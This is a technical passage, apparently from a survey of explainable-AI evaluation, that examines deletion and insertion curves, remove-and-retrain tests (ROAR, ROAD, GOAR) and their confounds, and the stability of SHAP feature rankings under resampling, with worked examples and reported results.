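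Finding the deletion order that gives the smallest area under the output curve is provably NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. A greedy search, which at each step deletes the feature whose removal lowers the output most, is optimal for additive models but can fail when features interact. For example, in the model 10 × OR(a, b) + 3c, deleting a or b alone doesn't change the output, so greedy search deletes c first. The outputs are then 13, 10, 10 and 0, an area of 33. Deleting a, b and then c gives 13, 13, 3 and 0, an area of 29.

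Wang and Wang therefore mainly use simulated annealing, which repeatedly swaps two items in the order and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. To check how close this came to the optimum, they divided images into 16 patches. There are about 21 trillion ways to order 16 patches but only 65,536 subsets, so they could test every subset and find the most damaging one of each size. No ranking can do better than those subsets, and the annealed rankings nearly matched them.

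They then compared TRACE with eight established explanation methods on six image classifiers, using 49 patches and three replacement values. The score was the area when deleting the least important patches first minus the area when deleting the most important first. In all 18 combinations of classifier and replacement value, TRACE scored 1.7 to 2.7 times as high as the best established method.

A ranking optimised for one direction of deletion could do badly in the other. When Wang and Wang searched only for the fastest drop under most-important-first deletion, deleting the lowest-ranked patches first also made the prediction fall quickly, so those patches were not unimportant. Rankings optimised for least-important-first deletion did well in both directions. Wang and Wang attribute this to out-of-distribution inputs, since a search for the fastest drop can succeed by finding whichever patches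 disrupt the image most. They recommend using large patches and either combining both directions or deleting the least important patches first.

Interactions alone could produce the same failure. In the model 10 × AND(a, b) + 3c, the best deletion order is a, c, b, which gives outputs of 13, 3, 0 and 0. Features a and b have identical roles, but this order ranks a first and b last because b contributes nothing once a is gone. Although b is ranked least important, deleting it first would also reduce the output from 13 to 3. Larger patches may help partly because they put interacting pixels in the same patch.

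### Training a network to produce high-scoring rankings

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) also optimises the insertion and deletion areas directly. They write that, to their knowledge, nobody had done this before, although TRACE did so two years earlier. The main difference is that TRACE runs a new search for every image, whereas their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to produce an importance map in one pass.

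The classifier stays fixed during this training. For each image, Ra-NEM picks a random number k, keeps the k highest-ranked pixels in the map, and replaces the rest with zeros, noise or a blur. It then adjusts the second network to raise the classifier's probability for the class it originally predicted. The average of that probability over all values of k is the area under the insertion curve. Choosing pixels is all-or-nothing and has no useful gradient, so the training uses a smooth approximation.

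Møller and colleagues prove that the ranking with the best area also gives the best set of features of every size, provided that these sets are nested, meaning that each one contains the next smaller one. Additive models satisfy this condition. The three-feature example does too, since its best sets are {1}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}.

The model 10 × AND(a, b) + 3c does not meet the condition. Its best single feature is c (output 3), but its best pair is a and b (output 10), and no ranking can put c first and also have a and b as its top two. The order a, b, c has the best insertion area, even though it puts the best single feature last. Møller and colleagues accept that the condition is unrealistic for many models, but argue that the method remains reasonable without it and that anyone who presents a single importance map implicitly makes the same assumption.

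They tested Ra-NEM on 1,000 photographs, scoring each method by its insertion area minus its deletion area:

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt) |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.456 (integrated gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

Ra-NEM had the highest average, 0.494, but came fifth on VGG16 even though it is trained on the score. Møller and colleagues suggest that the most important reason for the weaker result is that Ra-NEM has to predict a good map for a new image, whereas RISE tests the classifier on that image directly.

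A developer can also raise the score by changing the classifier instead of the explanation. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) adds deletion and insertion terms to the classifier's training objective. The deletion term increases the ratio of the model's probability for a class on the original input to its probability after the top-ranked features are deleted. A good score on such a model may reflect the training as much as the explanation method.

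### Is the winning ranking a better explanation?

Møller and colleagues argue that if faithfulness as measured by these curves is desirable, then maximising it directly is a principled way to build explanations. It would be odd to use the test to choose between two methods and then reject the ranking that does best on it. Wang and Wang add that an optimised ranking has a clear meaning. If it highlights part of a medical scan, a doctor knows that masking that part will change the prediction, while from an ordinary importance score the doctor learns only that the region is "somewhat important".

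Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, take the opposite view. They read the TRACE results as evidence that the sequence with the largest effect on the prediction departs from the purpose of an explanation, which is to reflect how the model behaves. Wang and Wang share some of this concern, warning that every metric has some explanation that maximises it and questioning whether that is "the desired explanation".

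The AND example supports the critics when the user wants to know how much each feature contributes, because the winning ranking separates two features with identical roles. It supports the other side when the user wants to know what to mask to change the output quickly, because after deleting a, there is no reason to delete b next.

Results on tests that a method was not trained to pass would be stronger evidence, and Ra-NEM has some. Its maps changed less than those of the other methods when Møller and colleagues added small amounts of noise to the images, and they changed almost completely when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights. However, the first result shows only that the maps are stable, and the second rules out only maps that ignore the classifier. Ra-NEM also needed to delete the smallest share of the image to change the prediction, 17% on ResNet50 compared with 24%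 for RISE, but this is another deletion test.

### Measures that disagree about the same explanations

Shanklin and colleagues also rely on a model with interactions to prove that faithfulness measures can contradict each other. They compare sufficiency and comprehensiveness with *infidelity*, the average squared difference between the change in output predicted by the importance scores and the actual change.

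Their model has four features and an output of 20 when all are present. Deleting the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The output never falls when a feature is added, so the result doesn't depend on a model that behaves erratically. They score three explanations, using the top two features of each for sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

| Importance scores | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
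|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on a different measure. The top explanation perfectly predicts the effect of deleting any one feature. But features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1. Adding either feature 3 or feature 4 raises it to at least 18, so deleting one of them while keeping the other lowers the output little.

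In an additive model, sufficiency and comprehensiveness would always select the same two features, because the pair that lowers the model's output most when deleted also preserves the most output when kept. Infidelity could still give a different result, because it depends on the sizes of the scores and not just their order.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures test different claims, so more accurate measurement can't settle such disagreements. A set of highlighted features might mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they are enough to support it. A list of scores might predict the effect of each deletion, or only give a ranking. The right measure therefore depends on what people take the explanation to mean, which depends on how they use it.

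Their case study is the notice that US lenders must send to people they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons using Shapley values that compare the applicant with an approved one. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other problems.

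The Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, so a notice that gives two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the interacting problems would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either problem in the notice. If the lender's figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

The deletion measures don't give a single answer either. Sufficiency also selects late payments and inquiries, which together account for 5.5 of the 9.5 points. Comprehensiveness selects late payments and one of the two interacting problems, because removing that pair lowers the log-odds by 7. Ranking by individual deletions selects both interacting problems, though once one is fixed, fixing the other would achieve nothing.

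Deleting features one at a time fails in the OR case, so Shanklin and colleagues don't propose it as the general rule. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty and both are present, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place. Both problems would therefore score zero, and neither would appear in the notice.

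## Deleting features and retraining the model

Deleting features can lower a fixed model's accuracy either because it removes information or because it produces inputs unlike the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate these causes by training a new model on the altered data. They call the test ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They reasoned that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned during training to treat it that way.

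### The procedure

ROAR works as follows:

1. Train a model on the original images.
2. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every image, in both the training set and the test set.
3. In each image, replace the top-ranked share of pixels with the average colour. Different images lose different pixels.
4. Train a new model from random starting weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
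5. Repeat for several shares, such as 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, training five models for each.

A good ranking should lower accuracy more than random removal does.

Hooker and colleagues first tried the test on artificial data with 16 features, built as x = a × z/10 + d × η + ε/10. The label was whether z, the signal, was positive. The other two terms are noise, with η shared by all the features and ε separate for each. Only four entries of a were nonzero, so only four features carried the signal. They fitted a linear model and deleted the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell early without retraining, as it would under a good ranking, but held steady with retraining until all 12 (75% of the features) were gone.

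The early fall in the test without retraining shows that the fixed model relies on the 12 uninformative features. A least-squares model gives these features some weight because they help it subtract the shared noise from the other four, and deleting them leaves that noise in place. Hooker and colleagues treat the fall as a mistake by the test, but it is misleading only about the task, since a new model can cancel most of the noise using the four informative features alone.

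### Results on photographs

Hooker and colleagues ran ROAR with a ResNet-50 classifier on three collections of photographs. On unmodified ImageNet images, the classifier was 76.68% accurate. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels cut its accuracy to 0.5% without retraining, but a retrained model reached 63.53%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore happened because the modified images were unlike those the model was trained on, rather than because they lacked information.

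The table shows the results for ImageNet when only 10% of the pixels remain. The last column comes from the opposite test, *keep and retrain*, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that blocks negative values during the backward pass. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients of noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of those copies' gradients. The Sobel filter highlights edges without using the model.

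| Ranking | Accuracy after removing the top 90% (lower is better) | Accuracy after keeping the top 10% (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 53.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 63.25% |
| Random | 63.53% | 63.60% |
| Sobel filter | 65.94% | 65.79% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 67.63% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 70.38% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 71.03% |

In the removal test, the three basic methods (the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did worse than random order on all three datasets and at every level, with one exception. Guided backpropagation beat random order by 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points when 10% of the pixels were removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad generally did no better than the basic methods. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared did far better than random order. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why, but they noticed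 that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

Hooker and colleagues considered keep and retrain a poor way to tell methods apart, because most of its results fell in a narrow range. But the order of the seven rankings in one column is the exact reverse of their order in the other. A ranking that correctly separates important pixels from unimportant ones should do well in both columns, and none of the seven does.

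The contrast between methods is even sharper on Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs. Removing the top half of pixels as ranked by SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients left accuracy at 66.65%, the same as on unmodified images. Removing the top half as ranked by VarGrad applied to guided backpropagation cut accuracy to 16.29%. This large fall shows that the removed pixels held information the retrained model could not find elsewhere. The unchanged accuracy is harder to interpret, because the removed pixels may have been irrelevant, other pixels may have carried the same information, or the pattern of removal may have revealed the correct label.

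### Redundancy and the change of model

With retraining, the test measures how relevant the removed features are to the task. Like EVAL-X, ROAR tests an explanation using a different model from the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too.

Redundant features weaken that argument. Model A, the blood pressure model from the first section, uses kilograms and age but doesn't use the identical pounds column. If an analyst removes the columns in the faithful order (kilograms, age, pounds) and retrains each time, the mean squared error starts at 0 and is then 0, 1 and 5. If the order is kilograms, pounds, age, the error starts at 0 and is then 0, 4 and 5. The second order scores better on ROAR, even though it ranks pounds, which model A doesn't use, above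 age, which it does.

Hooker and colleagues offer two replies. The first is to measure accuracy at many levels of removal, because a sudden drop shows that the last of a group of redundant features has been removed. In the example, the error jumps from 0 to 4 when the second weight column is removed. This shows the redundancy, but the faithful ranking still gets the worse score.

Their other reply is that if a model ignores some inputs, as when it selects features during training, the analyst should remove those inputs before the test. This works for model A. With pounds removed, removing kilograms and then age gives errors of 0, 4 and 5, while the reverse order gives 0, 1 and 5. It does not help with model C, which uses both weight columns. All three of its features tie, so every order is equally faithful, but ROAR still gives the orders different scores.

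Images are highly redundant because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. A new model can therefore recover much of the deleted information, reaching 63.53% accuracy with a random tenth of the pixels.

### When the shape of the mask reveals the class

A retrained model can also learn from the pattern of missing pixels. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation method marks the object, so ROAR blanks out the left side of some images and the right side of others. The retrained model can then tell which side the object was on from the position of the blank area. Accuracy stays high, so the good method gets a bad score.

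This example comes from Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, who call the problem *class information leakage*. They describe it with mutual information, I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If C is the class, M is the mask of removed pixels and x′ is the altered image, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

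The left side is what the new model can learn from the altered image. On the right, the first term is the class information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the class information in the mask itself. The last is the class information the mask would still add once the altered image is known. If all missing pixels have the same recognisable colour, the image reveals the mask completely, so the last term is zero and does not offset the second.

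To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on the masks, without any pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this classifier reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one version of integrated gradients. A classifier trained on the full images reached about 85%.

To fix this, they make the missing pixels hard to spot by setting each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours and adding a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the averages depend on each other, so the method solves for all of them together. The table shows how closely different tests' rankings of eight explanation methods matched after this change, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

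| Tests compared on CIFAR-10 | Rank correlation, single replacement colour | Rank correlation, weighted averages |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

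Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because it now made little difference to how the explanation methods ranked. Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), took 33 seconds per explanation method, compared with about 65 minutes for ROAR.

This is good evidence that the replacement colour caused much of the disagreement. It is weaker evidence that ROAD is correct, because two tests can agree and still share a bias. The improvement was less consistent on Food-101, where the weighted averages raised the agreement between removal orders when the model was retrained but slightly lowered it when the model was not retrained.

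Cai and colleagues object to changing the replacement value at all. Many explanation methods measure importance relative to a particular baseline, such as a black image. If the test replaces deleted features with a different value, it measures the effect of a different kind of removal from the one the explanation describes.

### Blurred maps and solid blocks

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) tests ROAR using the *data-processing inequality*, a result from information theory which states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Blurring an importance map without using the model therefore can't add information about the model. If ROAR measured that information, blurring should not improve the score.

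Song and colleagues compared blurred and original attribution maps across three image datasets, three levels of removal, and several explanation methods and baselines. Gaussian blurring lowered the retrained accuracy, which counts as an improvement, in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

They also give a small example of how this can happen. Each sample has two random bits, and the label is a copy of the first. Half of the models under study rely on the first bit and half on the second, and each model's importance map correctly ranks the bit it relies on highest. Removing the top-ranked bit therefore destroys the label information in only half of the cases. If a fixed map that always ranks the first bit highest replaces every map, removal destroys the label information every time. The ROAR score then improves, although the map no longer depends on the model.

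The blurring experiment has a weakness because the inequality limits how much information a map contains, not how accurate its ranking is. Averaging several noisy thermometer readings adds no information about the temperature, but the average may still be closer to the truth than a single reading. Similarly, blurring could make a noisy ranking more accurate, in which case the better score would reflect a real improvement.

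Comparing two kinds of random removal avoids this problem, because neither depends on the model. On CUB-200, another bird photo dataset, removing 50% of the pixels at random left accuracy at 70.99%, while removing one random rectangle of the same area cut it to 28.15%. With 90% removed, the figures were 61.95% and 5.33%. A method can therefore score well on ROAR by producing solid shapes, whether or not the model relies on what is inside them.

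This may partly explain VarGrad's large lead over random pixels on ImageNet, since VarGrad tends to remove whole objects. It could also help explain VarGrad's poor result on keep and retrain, because keeping a scattered tenth of the pixels preserves a rough version of the whole picture, while keeping a solid patch loses everything around it. Random rectangles would be a stricter baseline than random pixels for methods that produce solid shapes. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how smooth each method's masks are alongside its score.

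### Removing a direction instead of a pixel

Park, Seo and colleagues object to removing whole pixels in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024). Suppose images from two classes differ by 1 in one pixel and by 2 in another. A retrained model can separate the classes until both pixels are removed. An explanation that scores the pixels 1 and 2 therefore gets the same result after two removals as one that scores them 2 and 1, although only the first matches the proportions of the differences. The result also depends on the coordinates. If an analyst rotated the axes so that the whole difference lay along one of them, removing that coordinate alone would make the classes inseparable.

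GOAR instead treats the importance scores as a direction and subtracts them from each image. This can leave artificial patterns that a new model would learn to recognise. GOAR therefore cleans up the images with a diffusion model, which generates realistic data by removing noise, before training a new model on them. When Park and colleagues left out the cleaning step, the explanation methods again did worse than random.

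A test of GOAR used artificial data with 64 features, where the correct direction was known, and mixed the correct scores with increasing amounts of noise. GOAR's results got worse as the noise increased, while ROAR and ROAD gave the same results at every noise level.

They also used three tabular datasets with simple models, such as logistic regression, whose important features can be read directly from the model. They used six measures of how closely each explanation matched those features. Across the 18 combinations of dataset and measure, the correlation between a method's ROAR result and its match with the known features was always negative, ranging from −0.37 to −0.92. For GOAR it was always positive, from 0.15 to 1.00. The explanations that best matched the known features thus tended to do worst on ROAR, which is strong evidence against using ROAR to measure faithfulness.

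The objection about coordinates is less convincing. Park and colleagues concede that removing pixels is acceptable when the goal is to rank individual pixels. The same applies to table columns, since a lender wants to know about income or age, not a rotated mixture of the two. GOAR also depends on the quality of the diffusion model, and Cai and colleagues warn that using a generative model gives up precise control over what the test removes.

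### Features with negative scores

ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first. Signed methods give negative scores to features that count against the predicted class, so ROAR removes the strongest of these last. Cai and colleagues argue that this explains much of the poor performance of signed methods on ROAR, and they call it the *sign issue*.

For example, suppose a curved stroke appears in 60% of the images of class A, in 40% of the images of class B, and nowhere else. The stroke supports A, so it gets a positive score in images of A and a negative score in images of B. ROAR therefore deletes it from the images of A and leaves it in the images of B. The stroke was weak evidence for A before the deletion, but now every image that contains it belongs to B, and the retrained model can learn this rule. Hiding the gaps, as ROAD does, would not stop this leak, because the leak comes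 from pixels that are still visible.

Even parts of the correct object can get negative importance scores. A classifier usually computes a raw score for each class and converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If a feature raises the correct class's raw score a little and the other classes' raw scores a lot, the correct class's probability falls, and the feature gets a negative importance score for that probability.

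The effect was large on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Cai and colleagues removed the 90% of pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest, and a retrained model still reached 97.0% accuracy, compared with 78.6% after random removal. In one image of a 7, the remaining negative pixels formed a 1.

Ranking features by the size of their scores, regardless of sign, avoids this problem. Hooker and colleagues had already found that squaring the scores, which has the same effect, moved all three basic methods from below random to slightly above it. That result supports the negative-score explanation, but the small gain suggests that remaining confounds, such as redundancy, matter too.

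### Keeping the top features

Cai and colleagues prefer keep and retrain, because finding features that are enough to support a prediction is easier than finding every feature relevant to the task. They also propose two faster versions. One fine-tunes the original model on the altered images instead of training from scratch. The other fine-tunes only the last layer, which turns the features detected by earlier layers into class scores. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time, last-layer fine-tuning is about 100 times faster than full retraining. It also stays closer to the original model, because most of the network does not change.

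The table gives their results with 90% of the pixels removed. STL-10 is another collection of photographs.

| Dataset | Test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Remove and retrain (lower is better) | 78.6% | 88.9% | 89.3% | 97.0% |
| MNIST | Keep and retrain (higher is better) | 78.6% | 94.4% | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| MNIST | Keep and fine-tune last layer (higher is better) | 32.9% | 59.2% | 74.2% | 96.5% |
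| CIFAR-10 | Remove and retrain | 63.3% | 74.1% | 84.2% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Keep and retrain | 63.3% | 72.6% | 83.5% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Keep and fine-tune last layer | 19.1% | 19.8% | 23.9% | 31.6% |
| STL-10 | Remove and retrain | 60.2% | 62.2% | 65.9% | 60.7% |
| STL-10 | Keep and retrain | 60.2% | 60.4% | 62.7% | 72.0% |
| STL-10 | Keep and fine-tune last layer | 15.3% | 19.2% | 19.6% | 36.3% |

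Every method does worse than random on removal and better than random on both keeping tests. Integrated gradients comes first on every keeping test, but its lead over SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10 with full retraining is only 0.4 percentage points, smaller than the variation between training runs that Cai and colleagues report. Fine-tuning the last layer separates the methods more clearly.

Mask leakage also affects the test that keeps the top features. Rong and colleagues describe a worthless explanation that removes pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. A retrained model could infer the class from the mask, so the explanation would get a perfect score on keep and retrain. In general, a leak raises accuracy in both tests, so a method looks worse on removal and better on keeping, as in both tables.

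Fine-tuning only the last layer probably limits the leak, since the earlier layers can't learn new ways to recognise masks. It doesn't prevent it entirely, because those layers may already detect some of the masks' shapes. F-Fidelity avoids teaching the model any link between mask and class by fine-tuning on random masks.

Cai and colleagues also applied last-layer fine-tuning to two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a Swin transformer. They reported the area between two curves, one for keeping the top-ranked pixels and one for removing the pixels with the largest absolute scores. Integrated gradients scored 21.50 on the ResNet-50 but only 3.31 on the Swin transformer. A combination of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored about 30 on both.

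Cai and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failure. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a blank image to the real one, and a long stretch where the output barely changes can dominate that average. Interactions between features can also cancel out along the line. For f = (x₁ − x₂)², the output is zero at every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and integrated gradients gives both features a score of zero, even though setting either one alone to 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. Adding noise moves the points off the line, which may be why the combined method did better. They did not test either explanation directly.

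### Judging a test by its expected winner

Before running their experiments, Cai and colleagues predicted that integrated gradients would rank first, SmoothGrad second and the plain gradient last. Their keeping tests matched this order and ROAR did not, which they treat as evidence that the keeping tests work and that ROAR is distorted.

It is partly circular to count a test as valid only when it confirms the theory. Researchers test explanation methods because theoretical arguments don't establish which ones work on real models, and a test chosen this way can't independently support the theory. Cai and colleagues' test also gives an advantage to integrated gradients, the method they expect to win. They expect it to win because it compares the image with an explicit baseline, and their test replaces deleted pixels with that same baseline.

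The case against ROAR rests only partly on the expected order of the methods, though. The argument about negative scores explains how a leak arises, regardless of which method should perform best. The Swin transformer result also shows that the test used by ROAR's critics can contradict their expectations. But they blame integrated gradients for that result, while they blame the test when integrated gradients does poorly on ROAR. The expected order can't justify treating the two cases differently.

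GOAR shows how little researchers agree on the correct ranking of explanation methods. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad consistently did best, although Cai and colleagues expected both to do worse than integrated gradients. Comparisons with models whose important features are already known, like those on Park and colleagues' tabular data, are better evidence because they don't assume that any explanation method is correct. But such models are usually much simpler than the ones people need to explain.

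### Dropping columns from a table

With tabular data, an analyst can drop a whole column and refit the model. This requires no replacement value, and because every row loses the same column, the pattern of removal can't reveal the class. Redundancy and interactions between features are still problems.

Leave-one-covariate-out, which drops one column at a time, gives both weight columns in the blood pressure data a score of zero. Dropping the two together raises the error by 4, so testing correlated columns as a group detects importance that the individual scores miss. Interactions can instead make the individual scores add up to more than the total loss. Each of the two staircase switches gets a score of 50 percentage points of accuracy, although dropping both also lowers accuracy by only 50 points.

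*Recursive feature elimination* drops the least important feature, refits the model, ranks the remaining features again, and repeats. Hooker and colleagues note that this produces a ranking rather than testing one. In the blood pressure data, it might drop kilograms first, because its score is zero. Pounds would then have a score of 4 and age a score of 1, so age would go next. The final order would be pounds, age, kilograms, with two identical columns at opposite ends.

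Ranking again after each refit also matters when the analyst removes the most important features first. Hooker and colleagues warn that with simple decision trees and redundant features, a random ranking can appear to beat the best possible one, because the original tree ignored features that a new tree will use. They solve this by recomputing importance after every refit. After the analyst removes kilograms, for example, the new ranking puts pounds first, and removing pounds as well raises the error to 4. But each ranking then describes a different model, so the sequence no longer tests the original explanation. Lee and colleagues study the change in the ranking itself, using feature cutting, their version of column removal.

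Refitting takes a lot of computation when a table has many columns. *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods* (Lamens and Bajorath, 2025) uses 2,048 binary features, which describe the surroundings of each atom, to predict whether chemical compounds act on particular proteins. Different ways of calculating Shapley values for the same accurate predictions gave results that agreed little. Leave-one-covariate-out would require refitting each model 2,048 times, and more to average out the variation between training runs. It could show which structural features the prediction task requires, but not which set of Shapley values better describes the model that made the predictions.

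## Deleting samples at random to see whether the ranking holds

An importance ranking depends on the samples as well as the features. If deleting a random tenth of the rows puts a different feature at the top, the original order depended partly on which rows happened to be in the dataset. Analysts can check for this by deleting samples at random, ranking the features again and comparing the two orders. Lee and colleagues' data cutting is one version of this stability test.

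### Comparing two rankings

The test has five steps:

1. Rank the features using all the samples.
2. Delete a random share of the samples, such as 20%.
3. Rank the features again with the same method, using only the remaining samples.
4. Measure how closely the new ranking matches the original.
5. Repeat with many random deletions, and report the average match and its spread.

The usual measure of the match is Spearman's rank correlation. If there are no ties, it is

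ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. It ranges from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones.

Another common measure, *Jaccard similarity*, compares only the top k features. It is the number of features in both top-k lists divided by the number in at least one of them. Two top-five lists with four features in common have a similarity of 4/6, or 0.67.

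Suppose the original order is income, age, debt, job, region. The table compares three new rankings, each with one pair of neighbours swapped.

| New ranking | Sum of d² | Spearman | Top-1 Jaccard | Top-2 Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| age, income, debt, job, region | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| income, debt, age, job, region | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.33 |
| income, age, debt, region, job | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

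Spearman's correlation gives a swap at the top of the ranking the same weight as a swap at the bottom. The top-k measures don't change when two features within the top k swap places, but they change sharply when a feature inside the top k swaps with one outside it.

The choice of measure can change which model looks most stable. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six kinds of model to predict whether medical supplies travelled by air or by surface. The dataset had 5,964 shipments and 47 features, 38 of which marked the destination country. They trained each model on 20 random selections of 80% of the shipments, ranked the features with SHAP each time, and compared all 190 pairs of rankings.

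Logistic regression had the highest average Spearman correlation, 0.917, while two models built from many decision trees scored between 0.76 and 0.79. But the two tree models had the most stable top five features, with Jaccard similarities of 0.80 and 0.76. Balfaqih and Arief attribute the reversal to the many features with almost no importance. The order of those features is mostly noise, but Spearman's correlation gives it as much weight as the order at the top.

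Comparing the scores themselves can give yet another answer. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compared repeated SHAP runs with a randomised baseline. Almost no pair of runs was as far apart as the baseline, measured by the straight-line distance between the scores. Yet on one credit dataset, two runs disagreed about the top feature in 32% to 43% of comparisons, depending on the setup. When several features have similar scores, a small change can reorder them.

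### Three pools of samples

A SHAP ranking uses three sets of samples, and deleting from each tests something different. The model learns from *training samples*. The analyst then calculates SHAP values for the *explained samples* and averages their absolute values to get one score per feature. SHAP simulates the absence of a feature by replacing its value with values from *background samples* and averaging the model's outputs.

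| Samples deleted | What stays the same | What a changed ranking indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Training samples | Explained samples | The fitted model depends on which samples it learned from |
| Explained samples | Model and background | The average importance is poorly estimated |
| Background samples | Model and explained samples | The simulation of absence is imprecise |

Each new split in Balfaqih and Arief's experiment changed all three pools at once, so their results show how much the whole procedure varies but not which pool causes the variation.

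### Changing the explained samples

A feature ranking based on an average over explained samples can stabilize with few samples. In *φ-test*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained random forests on seven tabular datasets and ranked the features by SHAP using 50, 100 or 300 explained samples. They compared each ranking with a reference based on up to 600 samples, over 20 random splits of the data. With 50 samples, the average overlap with the reference top five was between 92% and 100%, and the average rank correlation was between 0.96 and 1.00. Increasing the number of samples to 300 changed little.

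These figures somewhat overstate the agreement. Two of the datasets have only four or five usable features, so their top-five overlap is 100% by definition. The smaller samples may also have come from the same pool as the reference, which would raise the agreement.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2024), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, are more pessimistic about ranking features from 50 samples. They trained a model on bike-sharing data, kept it fixed, and drew 1,000 separate sets of 50 samples to explain. The features came out in the same order in 69.4% of the sets. In another 29.1%, the only difference was that the month and the working-day indicator swapped places.

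Kim and colleagues' seven datasets also include bike-sharing data, for which the average rank correlation at 50 samples was 0.990. The two results are compatible because swapping two neighbours in a ranking of 12 features lowers Spearman's correlation only from 1 to 0.993. Fifty samples can therefore be enough to identify the important features but too few to establish which of two similarly important ones ranks higher.

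### Confidence intervals and significance tests for ranks

Neuhof and Benjamini propose reporting a confidence interval for each feature's rank. Their method compares every pair of features with a paired t-test, which checks whether one feature's importance is consistently higher than the other's across the explained samples. It then corrects for the large number of tests. A feature's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of features that score significantly higher, and its worst is the total number of features minus the number that score significantly lower.

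For example, suppose that out of five features, only one scores significantly higher than debt and only one significantly lower. Debt's interval then runs from rank 2 to rank 4.

The intervals are *simultaneous*, meaning that with at least the stated probability, every interval contains its feature's true rank. The true rank is the one the same model and method would produce with unlimited explained samples. In simulations with a 90% target, the intervals were correct almost 100% of the time, so they are wider than necessary.

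A simpler approach is to rank the features on many random resamples and report the range of ranks. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, intervals built this way sometimes fell short of their target coverage. The spread of ranks across random deletions is therefore useful for describing sensitivity, but analysts shouldn't present it as a confidence interval.

Rank intervals also handle unimportant features sensibly. In a dataset with 118 features, 31 had an importance of exactly zero. Any strict order among those 31 would have been meaningless, and the method gave each of them an interval covering all 31 bottom places.

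Comparing every pair of features requires a heavy correction for multiple comparisons, which makes real differences harder to detect. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, avoid this by testing ranks from the top down. Their procedure tests whether the top feature beats all the others, then whether the second beats all those below it, and so on until a test fails. The calculation accounts for the analyst having chosen which feature to test because it had the highest score.

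They applied the procedure to SHAP values for individual predictions, where the noise comes from SHAP's random sampling of feature subsets. For more than a quarter of the applicants tested in a German credit dataset, they could not verify even the top feature at the 5% level. The procedure also works for scores averaged over explained samples, since these too are averages of random draws.

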